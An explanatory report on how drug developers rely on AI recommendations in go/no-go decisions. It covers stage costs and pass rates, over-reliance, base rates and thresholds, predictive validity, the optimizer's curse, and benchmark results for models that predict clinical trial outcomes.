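# Reliance on AI Recommendations in Drug Development Decisions

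## How drug development decisions are made and where AI enters them

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that a regulator will allow on the market. It starts with a guess about biology, often that blocking a particular protein will help patients, and runs through laboratory and animal tests to three phases of trials in people. At the end of each stage, somebody has to decide whether the results justify paying for the next one or the programme should stop. The industry calls this formal choice a go/no-go decision, and most programmes are eventually stopped.

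AI systems now provide some of the advice used in these decisions. They rank proteins and molecules, estimate a trial's chance of success, suggest doses, sort reports of side effects and draft documents that regulators require. People who act on this output without knowing how accurate it is, or ignore it when it is accurate, can spend years on a useless drug, drop a good one or expose patients to harm.

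### From target to factory

The earliest choice is the target, the molecule in the body that the drug will act on. Research scientists choose it, and a head of research (or, at a start-up, the founders and their investors) agrees to pay for the work. The scientists rely on indirect evidence from genetic links between a protein and a disease, experiments on cells, and other groups' papers. Chemists or protein engineers then make and test compounds until one looks good enough to nominate as a candidate. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, an article on not-for-profit drug making, puts the chance of approval from the research stage at under 1%. Costs this early are hard to attribute to any one drug. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports a 2010 estimate by Paul and colleagues that discovery and preclinical work together cost $281 million per new drug, about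 a third of the total.

Preclinical tests come next. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early testing methods, lists cell lines, organoids (small pieces of lab-grown tissue), organ-on-a-chip devices and animals as the usual means of testing. Toxicologists report the results to a research committee, which decides whether the candidate is safe enough to try in people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also allow the first human trial, and an ethics board must approve the trial plan.

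In Phase I, doctors give rising doses to a small group to learn how much people can tolerate. The average trial enrols 51 people, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). In Phase II, patients with the disease take the drug, about 235 per trial. This is usually the first serious test of whether it works. Phase III repeats that test in more patients, about 630 per trial, and commonly involves three trials. The company then applies to the FDA or another country's regulator, which reviews the trial data and decides whether to approve the drug.

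In a large company, a committee of senior executives makes the go/no-go decisions between phases, weighing trial results against cost, competition and likely sales. A portfolio office prepares the committee's papers. EY's *How AI can support decision-making in drug development portfolios*, a consultancy article, describes this office running simulations with dozens of inputs and summarizing them in charts and a narrative, with no industry-wide practice to follow. AI has an obvious use in this work, and Sanofi, the French drug company, has already brought an AI agent into its committee.

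For as long as a drug is sold, the factory's quality unit must use test results and production records to decide whether to release each batch.

The costs and durations in the table below come from Sertkaya and colleagues, who estimated them from trial contracts, FDA databases and published studies, mostly for 2000–2018. The pass rates for the human trials and the FDA review come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an analysis of 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023 for the data firm Citeline.

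| Stage | Length (months) | Cost of the stage (millions of 2018 dollars) | Programmes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | 11.8 | 68% |
| Phase I | 28 | 7.1 | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 34 | 21.0 | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 38 | 89.3 | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 16 | 2.6 | 91.8% |

The 68% figure comes from Sertkaya and colleagues. Their $11.8 million is the least certain number in the table because they derived it from an older study's ratio of preclinical to clinical spending. Costs rise most steeply after Phase II. A committee that sends a drug into Phase III commits roughly $90 million, more than four times the cost of Phase II, on odds slightly better than even.

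Together with studies after approval, these stage costs add up to $172.7 million per successful drug, not counting failures. Adding each success's share of the cost of failures raises Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate to $515.8 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) gives a much higher average of $2.67 billion for 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Deloitte starts from total research and development spending at 20 of the largest companies, including the effect of acquisitions, while Sertkaya and colleagues multiply the number of patients by the cost per patient.

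Pass rates also depend on what a study counts. Multiplying Chancellor's last four rates gives a 6.7% chance that a programme entering Phase I ends in approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, report 14.3% for 18 large companies. Chancellor counts every pairing of a drug with a disease, whereas Schuhmacher and colleagues count each active ingredient once and stop at its first approval. A drug that fails in four diseases and wins approval in a fifth is therefore one success in five for Chancellor and one in one for Schuhmacher and colleagues. Rates also vary by disease, and Chancellor reports 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.7% for cancer.

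These rates reflect company decisions as well as how good the drugs were. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and Chancellor attributes much of the fall to companies looking for early signs of efficacy and stopping weak drugs sooner. He also names poor market prospects as a leading reason for dropping a drug. Because a "failure" in the data is often a business decision, a model trained on past failures learns patterns in how companies choose which drugs to drop, along with the biology.

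### Five kinds of recommendation

AI output reaches all of these stages. What differs most between its uses is how long a mistake can stay hidden.

The earliest AI recommendations in drug development rank targets and molecules. At small companies, most AI-enabled programmes (those in which AI helped choose the target, the molecule or the disease) use it to design a molecule against a known target, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites 22 candidates from Insilico, a company that works this way. Each took 12 to 18 months from the start of the project to nomination, compared with a typical two and a half to four years. A bench test can show within weeks that a proposed molecule does not bind its target, but a wrong target may not become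 apparent until Phase II. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average durations, those results arrive almost seven years after preclinical testing begins. Roland's 75% Phase I pass rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies is therefore only weak evidence about their targets. If the software ranks a good target too low, the company may never discover the mistake unless a competitor pursues that target.

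Probabilities of success are estimates of the chance that a programme will pass a given stage or reach approval. The Hierarchical Interaction Network, one of several models in the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, predicts a trial's outcome from the molecule, the disease and the rules on who may enrol. The result comes two or three years later, but a single result is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because a drug with a 30% chance of success still fails 70% of the time. A better test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of programmes given a 30% chance, about 30% should succeed. Measuring calibration requires dozens of finished programmes, and those that the company stopped on the model's advice can't be included because they have no outcome to compare with the forecast.

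The newest pressure on trial design and dose comes from American policy. The Trump administration is pushing to reduce animal testing, and Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that companies are spending heavily on software that simulates toxicity and that demand is growing for tools that adjust doses for newborns and pregnant women. If such a tool sets a dose too high, side effects may appear within days. A dose that is too low causes no alarming effects, and the trial ends about three years later without showing a benefit, just as it would if the drug did not work. When a simulation replaces an animal test, the company also loses a chance to catch the simulation's errors before exposing anyone to the drug.

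Other systems assess individual patients or safety reports. An earlier Deloitte report, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, described companies automating the processing of adverse events, which are harmful occurrences in people who have taken a drug. An error about one patient can cause harm within hours, for instance when a model clears a patient for a trial even though their kidneys cannot handle the drug. If software files a serious safety report as routine, the error can last much longer, because the company may notice it only when similar cases accumulate.

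Finally, language models write text about procedures and regulations, such as a cleaning protocol for a factory or an answer about which tests the law requires before a product ships. This is the easiest kind of output to check, because a reader who looks up the regulation can find a mistake in minutes. If nobody checks, the mistake can remain until an inspector arrives. The FDA's warning letter to a manufacturer named Purolea concerns AI output of this kind.

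### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on an AI output beyond what the system's demonstrated accuracy for that use supports, whether or not the result turns out well. Research on human–computer interaction often defines it by error instead. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when one should not. That definition works for a medical scan, where a specialist can soon establish the right answer, but it works badly for a drug, because nobody knows at the time of the decision whether the recommendation is wrong, and they may not know for years. The committee can know how well the system has performed on similar questions, so it is fairer to judge the committee's reliance by that.

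Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring an output whose demonstrated accuracy would justify following it. Psychologists have studied one form, "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an accurate system, sometimes because they have seen it make a mistake.

Both terms describe behaviour rather than a state of mind. Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence or one's own judgement, and it is one of several causes of over-reliance. A committee whose members distrust a model may still follow it because they have only an hour to review twelve programmes. More generally, Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system.

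The resulting mistakes are either commission errors or omission errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a team advances a toxic molecule because the software scored it as safe. An omission error is failing to act because the system did not prompt the action. The earlier Deloitte report suggests, as a saving, that factory staff could investigate only the batches a model flags as likely to have quality problems. Staff working that way would have no reason to investigate a bad batch that the model missed.

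These definitions all depend on accuracy demonstrated through validation, which means testing a model on data it has not seen, for its intended use. People tend to forget that validation is specific to the intended use. A dosing model may predict drug levels in adults very well and still have no validation for newborns, whose livers and kidneys clear drugs differently.

Since 72% of programmes fail in Phase II, a failed drug is poor evidence that anyone misused a model. Suppose thorough testing has shown a model to be well calibrated, and it gives a drug a 45% chance of passing Phase II. That is far above the average, and a committee may have good reason to go ahead. The drug will still fail more often than not, and if it does, nobody has over-relied on anything. Drugs failed at similar rates long before AI: *Six decades of evidence* puts clinical failure between about 80% and 91% since the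 1960s and attributes some 77% of reported failures to biological factors. (The article is a reply to a critic who lays more of the blame on development decisions and economics. On either account, most of these failures needed no help from an algorithm.)

Luck can also hide over-reliance. Suppose a company picks ten drugs for Phase II using an untested model whose scores are no better than chance. If each drug has the average 28% chance of passing and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%. The company will almost certainly have a success to show its investors, even though it over-relied on the model in all ten choices.

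Establishing over-reliance requires a record of what the system recommended, how accurate it had been shown to be for that use, what other evidence the decision-makers had, and how much weight they gave the recommendation. Without that record, a drug's failure does not show that its developers relied too much on AI.

### How widely companies use AI

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development ran the survey with the clearest method. *The Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports 302 responses about AI use in 36 activities involved in planning trials, running them and submitting the results to regulators. On average across these activities, 36.9% of respondents were not using AI, 30.3% were starting or piloting it, 22.1% had moved partly beyond pilots, and 10.7% had fully implemented it, defined as using AI in most trials through a repeatable process.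 Respondents came from drug companies, contract research organisations (firms that run trials for hire) and technology vendors, and including the vendors may have raised the adoption figures.

Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026) reports that a third of surveyed organisations use AI in at least a handful of their trials, while the rest are exploring or piloting it. It also reports that 82% had started within the previous 18 months. Medidata sells software for clinical trials, so its figures deserve some caution, but the one-third figure matches the Tufts total for partial and full use. The FDA's drug centre received 170 drug applications with AI elements in 2023, up from three in 2018, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions*.

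Some higher figures in circulation instead measure how important companies consider AI. For example, the law firm White & Case (2026) reports that three-quarters of life sciences companies call AI crucial or very important to their strategy. Deloitte observes that AI has not yet delivered at scale the savings that companies hoped for, and blames their habit of running isolated pilots.

Evidence on go/no-go decisions is thinner than evidence on trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) lists portfolio decision-making among the processes on which AI has a growing effect, but it doesn't count the committees that use AI. Even a good count would not answer the main question, which is how much companies rely on AI when they use it. Under the Tufts definition, a company that generates an AI score for every trial and then ignores it would count as a full user, while one that based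 a single $90 million Phase III programme on an unchecked score could still be in the pilot group.

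## How errors in a recommendation turn into costs

When a company bases a $90 million Phase III programme on an unchecked score, the likely cost of a mistake depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of the candidates were good to begin with, and how much money is at stake in each decision. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and do not describe any real tool or drug.

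### Base rates

Suppose a tool recommends "go" for 80% of good candidates and "stop" for 70% of bad ones. The table shows the results for two pools of 1,000 candidates that differ only in the base rate, the share of good candidates before anyone uses the tool.

| | 300 good candidates | 50 good candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Good, tool recommends "go" | 240 | 40 |
| Good, tool recommends "stop" | 60 | 10 |
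| Bad, tool recommends "go" | 210 | 285 |
| Bad, tool recommends "stop" | 490 | 665 |
| Share of "go" recommendations that are right | 53% | 12% |

In the richer pool, 53% of the "go" recommendations are right and the company stops 60 good drugs. In the poorer pool the tool makes errors at exactly the same rates, but only 12% of its "go" recommendations are right, because the 285 bad candidates it lets through swamp the 40 good ones. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 73% to 70.5%. (A rule of stopping everything in the poorer pool would be 95% accurate and would never find a drug.)

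The same calculation is quicker using odds. This tool recommends "go" for 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, so a "go" multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 80/30, or about 2.7. Odds of 3 to 7 (30%) become 8 to 7 (53%), and odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become 8 to 57 (12%). More than half of Phase III programmes pass, so a company that validates a tool on them and then uses it on newly proposed targets should expect many more wrong "go" recommendations, even if the tool's error rates stay the same.

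### The go/no-go threshold

Whether 12% is good enough depends on the money. The basic rule is to advance a programme if

probability of success × value if it succeeds > cost of going ahead.

The value of success is what the drug would earn after later costs, discounted to today. Money already spent doesn't count. If going ahead costs $50 million and success is worth $400 million, the threshold probability of success is 50/400, or 12.5%.

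By this rule, the tool is useless in the poorer pool because it would never change a decision. Without it, the company would stop every candidate, since 5% is well below the threshold. A "go" raises the probability to 12.3%, which is still just below the threshold. In the richer pool, the probability is 53% after a "go" and 11% after a "stop". These fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the company should follow both recommendations.

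Many tools give a probability of success instead of a "go" or "stop", so the size of the number matters. Suppose a programme costs $50 million and returns $400 million if it succeeds. If the tool gives it a 25% chance when the true chance is 8%, the committee expects to gain 0.25 × 400 − 50 = $50 million, but the true expected value is 0.08 × 400 − 50, a loss of $18 million.

This is why a tool needs calibration as well as good ranking. A tool that overstates every probability by a factor of 25/8 still ranks the programmes perfectly, so a test of ranking would miss the error. But every programme with a true probability above 4% would clear the 12.5% threshold, and the company would fund those between 4% and 12.5% at an expected loss. A tool that halves every probability also ranks perfectly, but it would lead the company to stop every programme between 12.5% and 25%, all of which were worth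 funding.

Ranking alone is enough in the narrower case where a company has already decided to fund, say, three of twelve programmes with similar costs and values, and is confident that the best three clear the threshold. A tool can also be well calibrated but no help in choosing between programmes, for example if it gives every Phase II programme the industry average of 28%.

### Wrong "go" and wrong "stop"

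With these numbers, a wrong "go" wastes $50 million and a wrong "stop" gives up $350 million, the $400 million value minus the $50 million cost. One good programme therefore covers the losses from seven bad ones, so the company breaks even when one programme in eight is good, which is the 12.5% threshold.

Because one kind of error costs so much more than the other, a less accurate tool can be the better one. Suppose a more lenient tool than the one above recommends "go" for 95% of good candidates and "stop" for only 30% of bad ones. In the pool with 300 good candidates, the lenient tool is right less than half the time, but it earns the company an average of $75.3 million per candidate in the pool, compared with $73.5 million for the stricter tool and $70 million for advancing every candidate.

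However, the lenient tool advances 775 programmes, more than any company can fund. If the budget covers 100, drawn at random from each tool's "go" list, the stricter tool yields $163 million per funded programme, against $97 million for the lenient one. Under a fixed budget, a wrong "go" also takes the place of a better candidate.

Neither a wrong "go" nor a wrong "stop" is always the worse error. *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials* treats wrongly rejecting a drug as obviously the more serious mistake, because the drug may never be studied further. That is right for a company with one good candidate and no comparable replacement, but much less clear for a company with a dozen equally promising alternatives. A company's calculations also leave out patients. A wrong "go" puts people through a trial of a useless or harmful drug, and a wrong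 "stop" deprives everyone whom the drug would have helped.

The next trial usually exposes a wrong "go" decision, and if it doesn't, a regulator may. But *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review, reports that wrong "stop" decisions are harder to correct. It also describes a "class effect", in which bad results for one drug lower managers' opinion of similar drugs, so one wrong "stop" may lead to others.

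This means companies see only some of their tools' errors. A company that follows the stricter tool in the richer pool will see 210 failures but will not learn that 60 of the drugs it stopped were good. Managers who respond to the failures they see will set a higher threshold for a "go". They will then see fewer failures, but the company will stop more good drugs without knowing it.

Drug developers wrongly stopped many effective drugs before AI tools were available. In *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, Burt, Button and colleagues (2017) simulated drug development, assuming that a Phase II trial of an effective drug has a 50% chance of detecting the effect (50% power). Raising the power to 80% increased economic productivity by 60.4% on average, though the gain depends on the simulation's inputs. If the 50% figure is roughly right, an AI tool that wrongly stops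 20% of good drugs may still be an improvement.

### Predictive validity

The examples so far hold the tool's error rates fixed, but a company can often choose between scoring candidates more accurately and scoring more of them, and AI makes it very cheap to score more. Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled this choice in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They wanted to explain why the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory methods became enormously faster and cheaper.

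In their model, each candidate has a score from a decision tool and a true usefulness in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, written ρ, is the tool's predictive validity. At ρ = 0 the scores are noise, and at ρ = 1 they rank the candidates perfectly by usefulness. The company advances candidates that score above a cut-off, and a candidate counts as good if its usefulness is above a separate cut-off.

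The cut-off on the score also indicates how many candidates a company must screen. To find one candidate in the top 1%, it must screen about 100, and to find one in the top 0.1%, about 1,000. Scannell and Bosley could therefore compare screening more candidates with using a better tool. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 increased the share of correct "go" decisions more than screening ten times as many candidates did, and in some conditions it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. When ρ was very low, extra screening made almost no difference.

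In 2022 Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, set out the model's assumptions:

- There are a great many possible candidates.
- Few of them, less than about 10%, would work in people.
- Tools exist that estimate usefulness before human trials.
- These tools differ in how well their scores correlate with usefulness and with each other.
- Companies advance candidates that pass some threshold, whether or not anyone has written it down.

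The main example in Scannell's 2016 paper assumes that one candidate in a thousand is good. With 10,000 candidates and a validity (ρ) of 0.4, about 5% of "go" decisions are right. Raising ρ to 0.5 doubles that to 10%, and getting the same result with ρ still at 0.4 would take about 40 times as many candidates. The paper also treats everything a company does before Phase I as one decision tool, and estimates that raising its validity by 0.1 could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering Phase I. The dollar figures come from a model pipeline with assumed costs and profits. Scannell's consultancy, which part-funded the paper, has clients that sell screening and disease models, so he has some commercial interest in the conclusion, though anyone can check the mathematics.

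A simple version fits in a few lines. Measure scores and true values in standard deviations from the average, and write each candidate's true value as

true value = ρ × score + remainder.

If scores and true values are jointly normal, the part of the true value that the score doesn't predict averages zero at every score. The highest-scoring of N candidates therefore has an expected true value of ρ, the correlation between scores and true values, times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

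| Candidates screened | Expected top score | Expected true value, ρ = 0.4 | Expected true value, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |

A company that screens 1,000 candidates with ρ = 0.4 can expect its pick to be 1.30 standard deviations better than average. Screening 10,000 raises that to 1.54, while improving the tool to ρ = 0.5 raises it to 1.62 with only 1,000 candidates. The top score rises very slowly as N grows, and the pick's expected quality rises by only a fraction ρ of each increase.

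Antibiotics may be a real example. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk found the forerunner of the first sulpha drug after testing perhaps a few hundred dyes in infected mice and bacterial cultures. About seven decades later, as Scannell and colleagues recount, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated campaigns of up to 500,000 compounds each and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth taking into trials. The campaigns tested compounds against isolated bacterial proteins, and a compound that binds to a protein in a dish may never get inside a living bacterium. If ρ was 0.8 for the older tests and 0.2 for the newer ones, the formula gives 2.2 for the best of 200 compounds and about 1.1 for the best of ten million. But nobody measured those correlations, and Scannell and colleagues acknowledge that broad-spectrum drugs were a harder goal and that the modern compound collections were poorly suited to it.

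Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, argue that some early AI companies repeated the mistake by choosing laboratory models that were convenient for machine learning but represented human disease poorly, and then running them faster. They name no companies and give no figures, so this is informed opinion. But the table shows that if AI raises N without changing ρ, most of the extra work is wasted.

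### Why the top-ranked candidate disappoints

The best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 and, at ρ = 0.5, an expected true value of 1.62. A committee that reads the score as a forecast will on average get half of what it expects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this kind of disappointment arises even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

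If three programmes are all worth nothing, and the estimate of each one's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. A company that picks that programme will expect 0.85 on average and get zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is the one with the most favourable error.

The effect is smaller when the programmes' true values differ. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations of the error when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Among 30 equally good programmes, the winning estimate is too high by about 2.0 standard deviations on average, and among 10,000 by 3.85. Human estimates have the same problem, but people rarely evaluate as many as 10,000 molecules.

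The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average for programmes of its kind. Suppose programmes are worth $50 million on average, and both their true values and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of $100 million. Half of the variation in the estimates is then noise, so the company should halve each estimate's distance from the average. A programme with an estimate of $250 million is worth about $150 million on average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a remedy of this kind to randomized experiments, where the versions that companies choose to launch often have inflated results.

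Shrinkage can also change how programmes rank. Suppose a second programme has an estimate of only $220 million, but the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of $50 million. The company should keep 80% of the estimate's distance from the average, which lowers it to $186 million but puts the programme ahead of the first. AI models are usually less accurate on molecules unlike those in their training data. If nobody adjusts for that, unfamiliar molecules will appear too often at the top of the list because their errors are larger.

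A tool that is well calibrated at every level has in effect already shrunk its estimates, but a company needs to check the tool's calibration among the highest scores, where there are the fewest examples. If the errors are similar across candidates, the top-ranked one is still the best choice, but the company shouldn't budget as though its estimate were accurate.

### How far the model holds

Whether a company gains more from better scores or from more candidates depends on how many candidates it has and how accurate its scores already are. With ten candidates and ρ at 0.4, adding candidates helps more. In the table, raising ρ to 0.5 gives 0.77, while screening 100 candidates gives 1.00. At N = 1,000, raising ρ by 0.1 beats a tenfold increase in candidates only if ρ starts below about 0.53. Scannell and Bosley warn that their numbers would be different in late clinical development, where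 good candidates are common. The tenfold rule therefore may not apply to a committee choosing among ten drugs for Phase III.

Scoring another 9,000 molecules with software may cost almost nothing, whereas a better disease model can take years to build. Screening more molecules can therefore be sensible even where it helps less, as long as nobody mistakes the resulting higher scores for evidence of a better tool.

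The model also treats candidates as independent, but ten thousand AI-designed variants of one molecule against one target are not, because they all fail if the target is wrong.

A more serious problem is that ρ may not hold at the extremes. Scannell and Bosley tried distributions other than the bell curve and got results that were often similar but sometimes different. Software that designs molecules to score as high as possible searches the region where the tool has been tested least. A correlation of 0.5 among ordinary molecules doesn't guarantee any correlation among the highest-scoring ones. Scannell and colleagues call the range in which a tool's output is predictive its "domain of validity", and they complain that drug researchers rarely state it.

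Finally, companies can seldom measure ρ. Scannell and colleagues say that distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample in the hundreds. By the usual formula, distinguishing 0.4 from 0.5 takes roughly 1,000 candidates with known outcomes for each tool, and no company has that many. A company will therefore probably not be able to detect a difference of 0.1, even though a difference of that size matters a great deal in the model.

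The missing outcomes of stopped candidates also distort any estimate of ρ. If a tool has ρ = 0.5 across the whole pool and the company advances the top tenth, the correlation among the advanced candidates will be only about 0.23. Managers who look back at their own programmes could easily conclude that a useful tool is nearly worthless and rely on it too little afterwards.

Scannell and colleagues suggest testing important tools on existing drugs whose usefulness in patients is already known. This works well for a laboratory test, but an AI model's results may be contaminated because its training data may include those drugs and their trial results.

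### When an imperfect tool is still worth using

It is fair to compare an AI tool with whatever the company would otherwise do, which is also imperfect. Scannell and colleagues count a committee's deliberations as a decision tool with its own predictive validity. Several of them had seen major funding decisions in which the supporting papers contained no information on the validity of the tests used. They also cite a review of 28 brochures for drugs entering Phase I, fewer than a third of which tried to justify the choice of animal model.

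An AI tool can be less accurate than the committee and still improve the committee's decisions. Suppose the committee's judgement has a validity of ρ = 0.4 and the AI score has a validity of 0.3. Replacing the committee with the tool would lower the validity from 0.4 to 0.3. But if the two are uncorrelated with each other, their best weighted average has a validity of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, which is higher than either has alone.

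The gain depends on the tool adding new information. If the correlation between the AI score and the committee's judgement is 0.6, the best combination reaches only 0.41. A correlation that high can easily occur when the model learned from the same published papers that the committee has read.

Agreement between two AI models can also mislead when both learned from the same data. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) describes a dataset of bitter and non-bitter compounds in which the features that best identified bitterness were pieces of sugar rings. Natural products are often bitter and often contain sugars, so the pattern mostly reflected which compounds happened to be in the dataset. Two models trained on it would probably agree because they had learned the same misleading pattern, and a company could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

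Using the second model as an extra filter can make the final list of candidates worse. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test lowers the share of correct "go" decisions if it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with usefulness in patients. The company then pays for another tool and screens more candidates for each success.

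## How well AI predicts clinical trial results

Adding an AI score to a committee's judgement helps only if the score contains information about which drugs will work. The most relevant tools for go/no-go decisions are success predictors, which forecast trial results. Sanofi already uses them in its investment decisions. In public tests they do better than guessing, but much of their accuracy comes from the trial's design and has little to do with the drug.

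### What success predictors learn from

Most success predictors start with data from a trial registry, usually ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database. A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, registers the disease, the treatments, the planned number of patients, the rules on who may enrol and the endpoints. Endpoints are the results the sponsor commits in advance to measuring, such as the share of patients alive after five years. Some predictors also use the drug's chemical structure, data about its target or the results of earlier trials.

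To learn from past trials, a model needs each one labeled as a success or failure. The registry doesn't include these labels, so developers have to choose how to define success. Some count a trial as a success if a regulator later approved the drug, and others if an endpoint showed a statistically significant benefit. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025), a doctoral project on neuroscience trials, used labels that researchers at the University of Illinois had inferred from several public sources.

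All of these labels mix the drug's effect with other factors. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, points out that success also depends on the number of patients, the choice of endpoint and the sponsor's strategy. For example, a weak drug may succeed in a trial of 5,000 patients while a better drug fails in a trial of 50.

Classical models, such as random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) and small neural networks, learn from thousands of labelled trials. They can detect that certain kinds of trials tend to succeed, but they have little information about a drug that wasn't in the training data. A large language model such as GPT-5 needs no labelled trials. It predicts the result from a description of the trial, using what it learned in training, which includes a lot of pharmacology and possibly the trial's result. Developers can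 also add retrieval, in which software finds similar finished trials and puts their results into the prompt.

The output is usually a probability, and two scores are commonly used to judge it. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

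Neither score means much by itself. AUC measures only ranking, so it can't detect poor calibration. The Brier score depends heavily on the base rate. If 28% succeed, forecasting 28% for every programme gives a Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. If 5% succeed, forecasting 5% every time gives less than 0.05, which looks very good even though the forecast uses no information about individual drugs. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, includes the same warning about low Brier scores.

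### CT Open

Testing a language model on old trials is difficult because the answers may be in its training data. A sponsor may take years to post results on the registry, but parts of them often appear much earlier in press releases, conference abstracts or financial reports. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a public platform. Each test has a cutoff date and includes only trials whose first results became public after that date.

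Finding out whether a result was already public turns out to be a lot of work. The filter has three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 searches the web for any result from each of more than 10,000 trials. Trials without one are no use for scoring, and dropping them leaves about 2,000.
2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 separately look for results from before the cutoff. If either finds one, the trial is out. The trial also needs a result from after the cutoff.
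3. A conventional search engine and four databases of medical papers provide a further check. GPT-5 reads each document they return to confirm that it concerns the same trial and reports a result.

Wang and colleagues then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending two to four hours and looking at more than 200 web pages for each. They found no earlier results for 49. The lead investigator of the other trial had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn, so the team removed that trial too. A search of Embase, a commercial database of medical literature, found no earlier results for any trial in the tests.

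The first test set, Winter 2025, has a cutoff of 31 January 2025 and contains 605 questions about 314 trials. Summer 2025 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025 and contains 857 questions about 240 trials. There are three types of question:

- Superiority questions ask whether the treatment was significantly better than the comparator, such as a placebo, on a particular endpoint.
- Comparative effect questions have three possible answers: significantly better, significantly worse, or no significant difference.
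- Endpoint questions ask whether the trial met an endpoint, or whether at least one group of patients in it did.

The table shows each model's balanced accuracy (%), which is the average of its accuracy on each possible answer. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions about superiority and endpoints, and 33% on comparative effect questions.

| Model | Endpoint, Winter | Endpoint, Summer | Superiority, Winter | Superiority, Summer | Comparative effect, Winter | Comparative effect, Summer |
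|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 71.5 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 79.1 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 72.3 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 74.6 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5 | 77.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 78.0 | 55.6 | 71.9 | 73.8 | 57.5 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 54.8 | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with retrieval | 81.9 | 62.7 | 69.6 | 74.1 | 55.2 | 50.0 |

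The last two columns are nearly useless. In the Summer set, the treatment was significantly worse in only one comparative effect question, which determines a third of the score.

The superiority columns are the most reliable because they cover 470 and 662 questions. On these questions, the language models reach about 74% on the Summer set, ahead of the random forest and the neural network. But Wang and colleagues also tested logistic regression, a simple statistical method, which scored 73.1%. On the Summer endpoint questions, both classical models in the table beat GPT-5 by more than eight points.

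The 74% figure is close to the 75% balanced accuracy of the stricter tool in the earlier worked example, which recognized 80% of good candidates and 70% of bad ones. That tool was worth following when 30% of candidates were good but useless when 5% were. The comparison is loose, because meeting an endpoint falls far short of winning approval, but it suggests that these models could help with some decisions. Koyun also cites studies in which human experts' forecasts were only modestly accurate, so the models may not need to be very accurate to match them.

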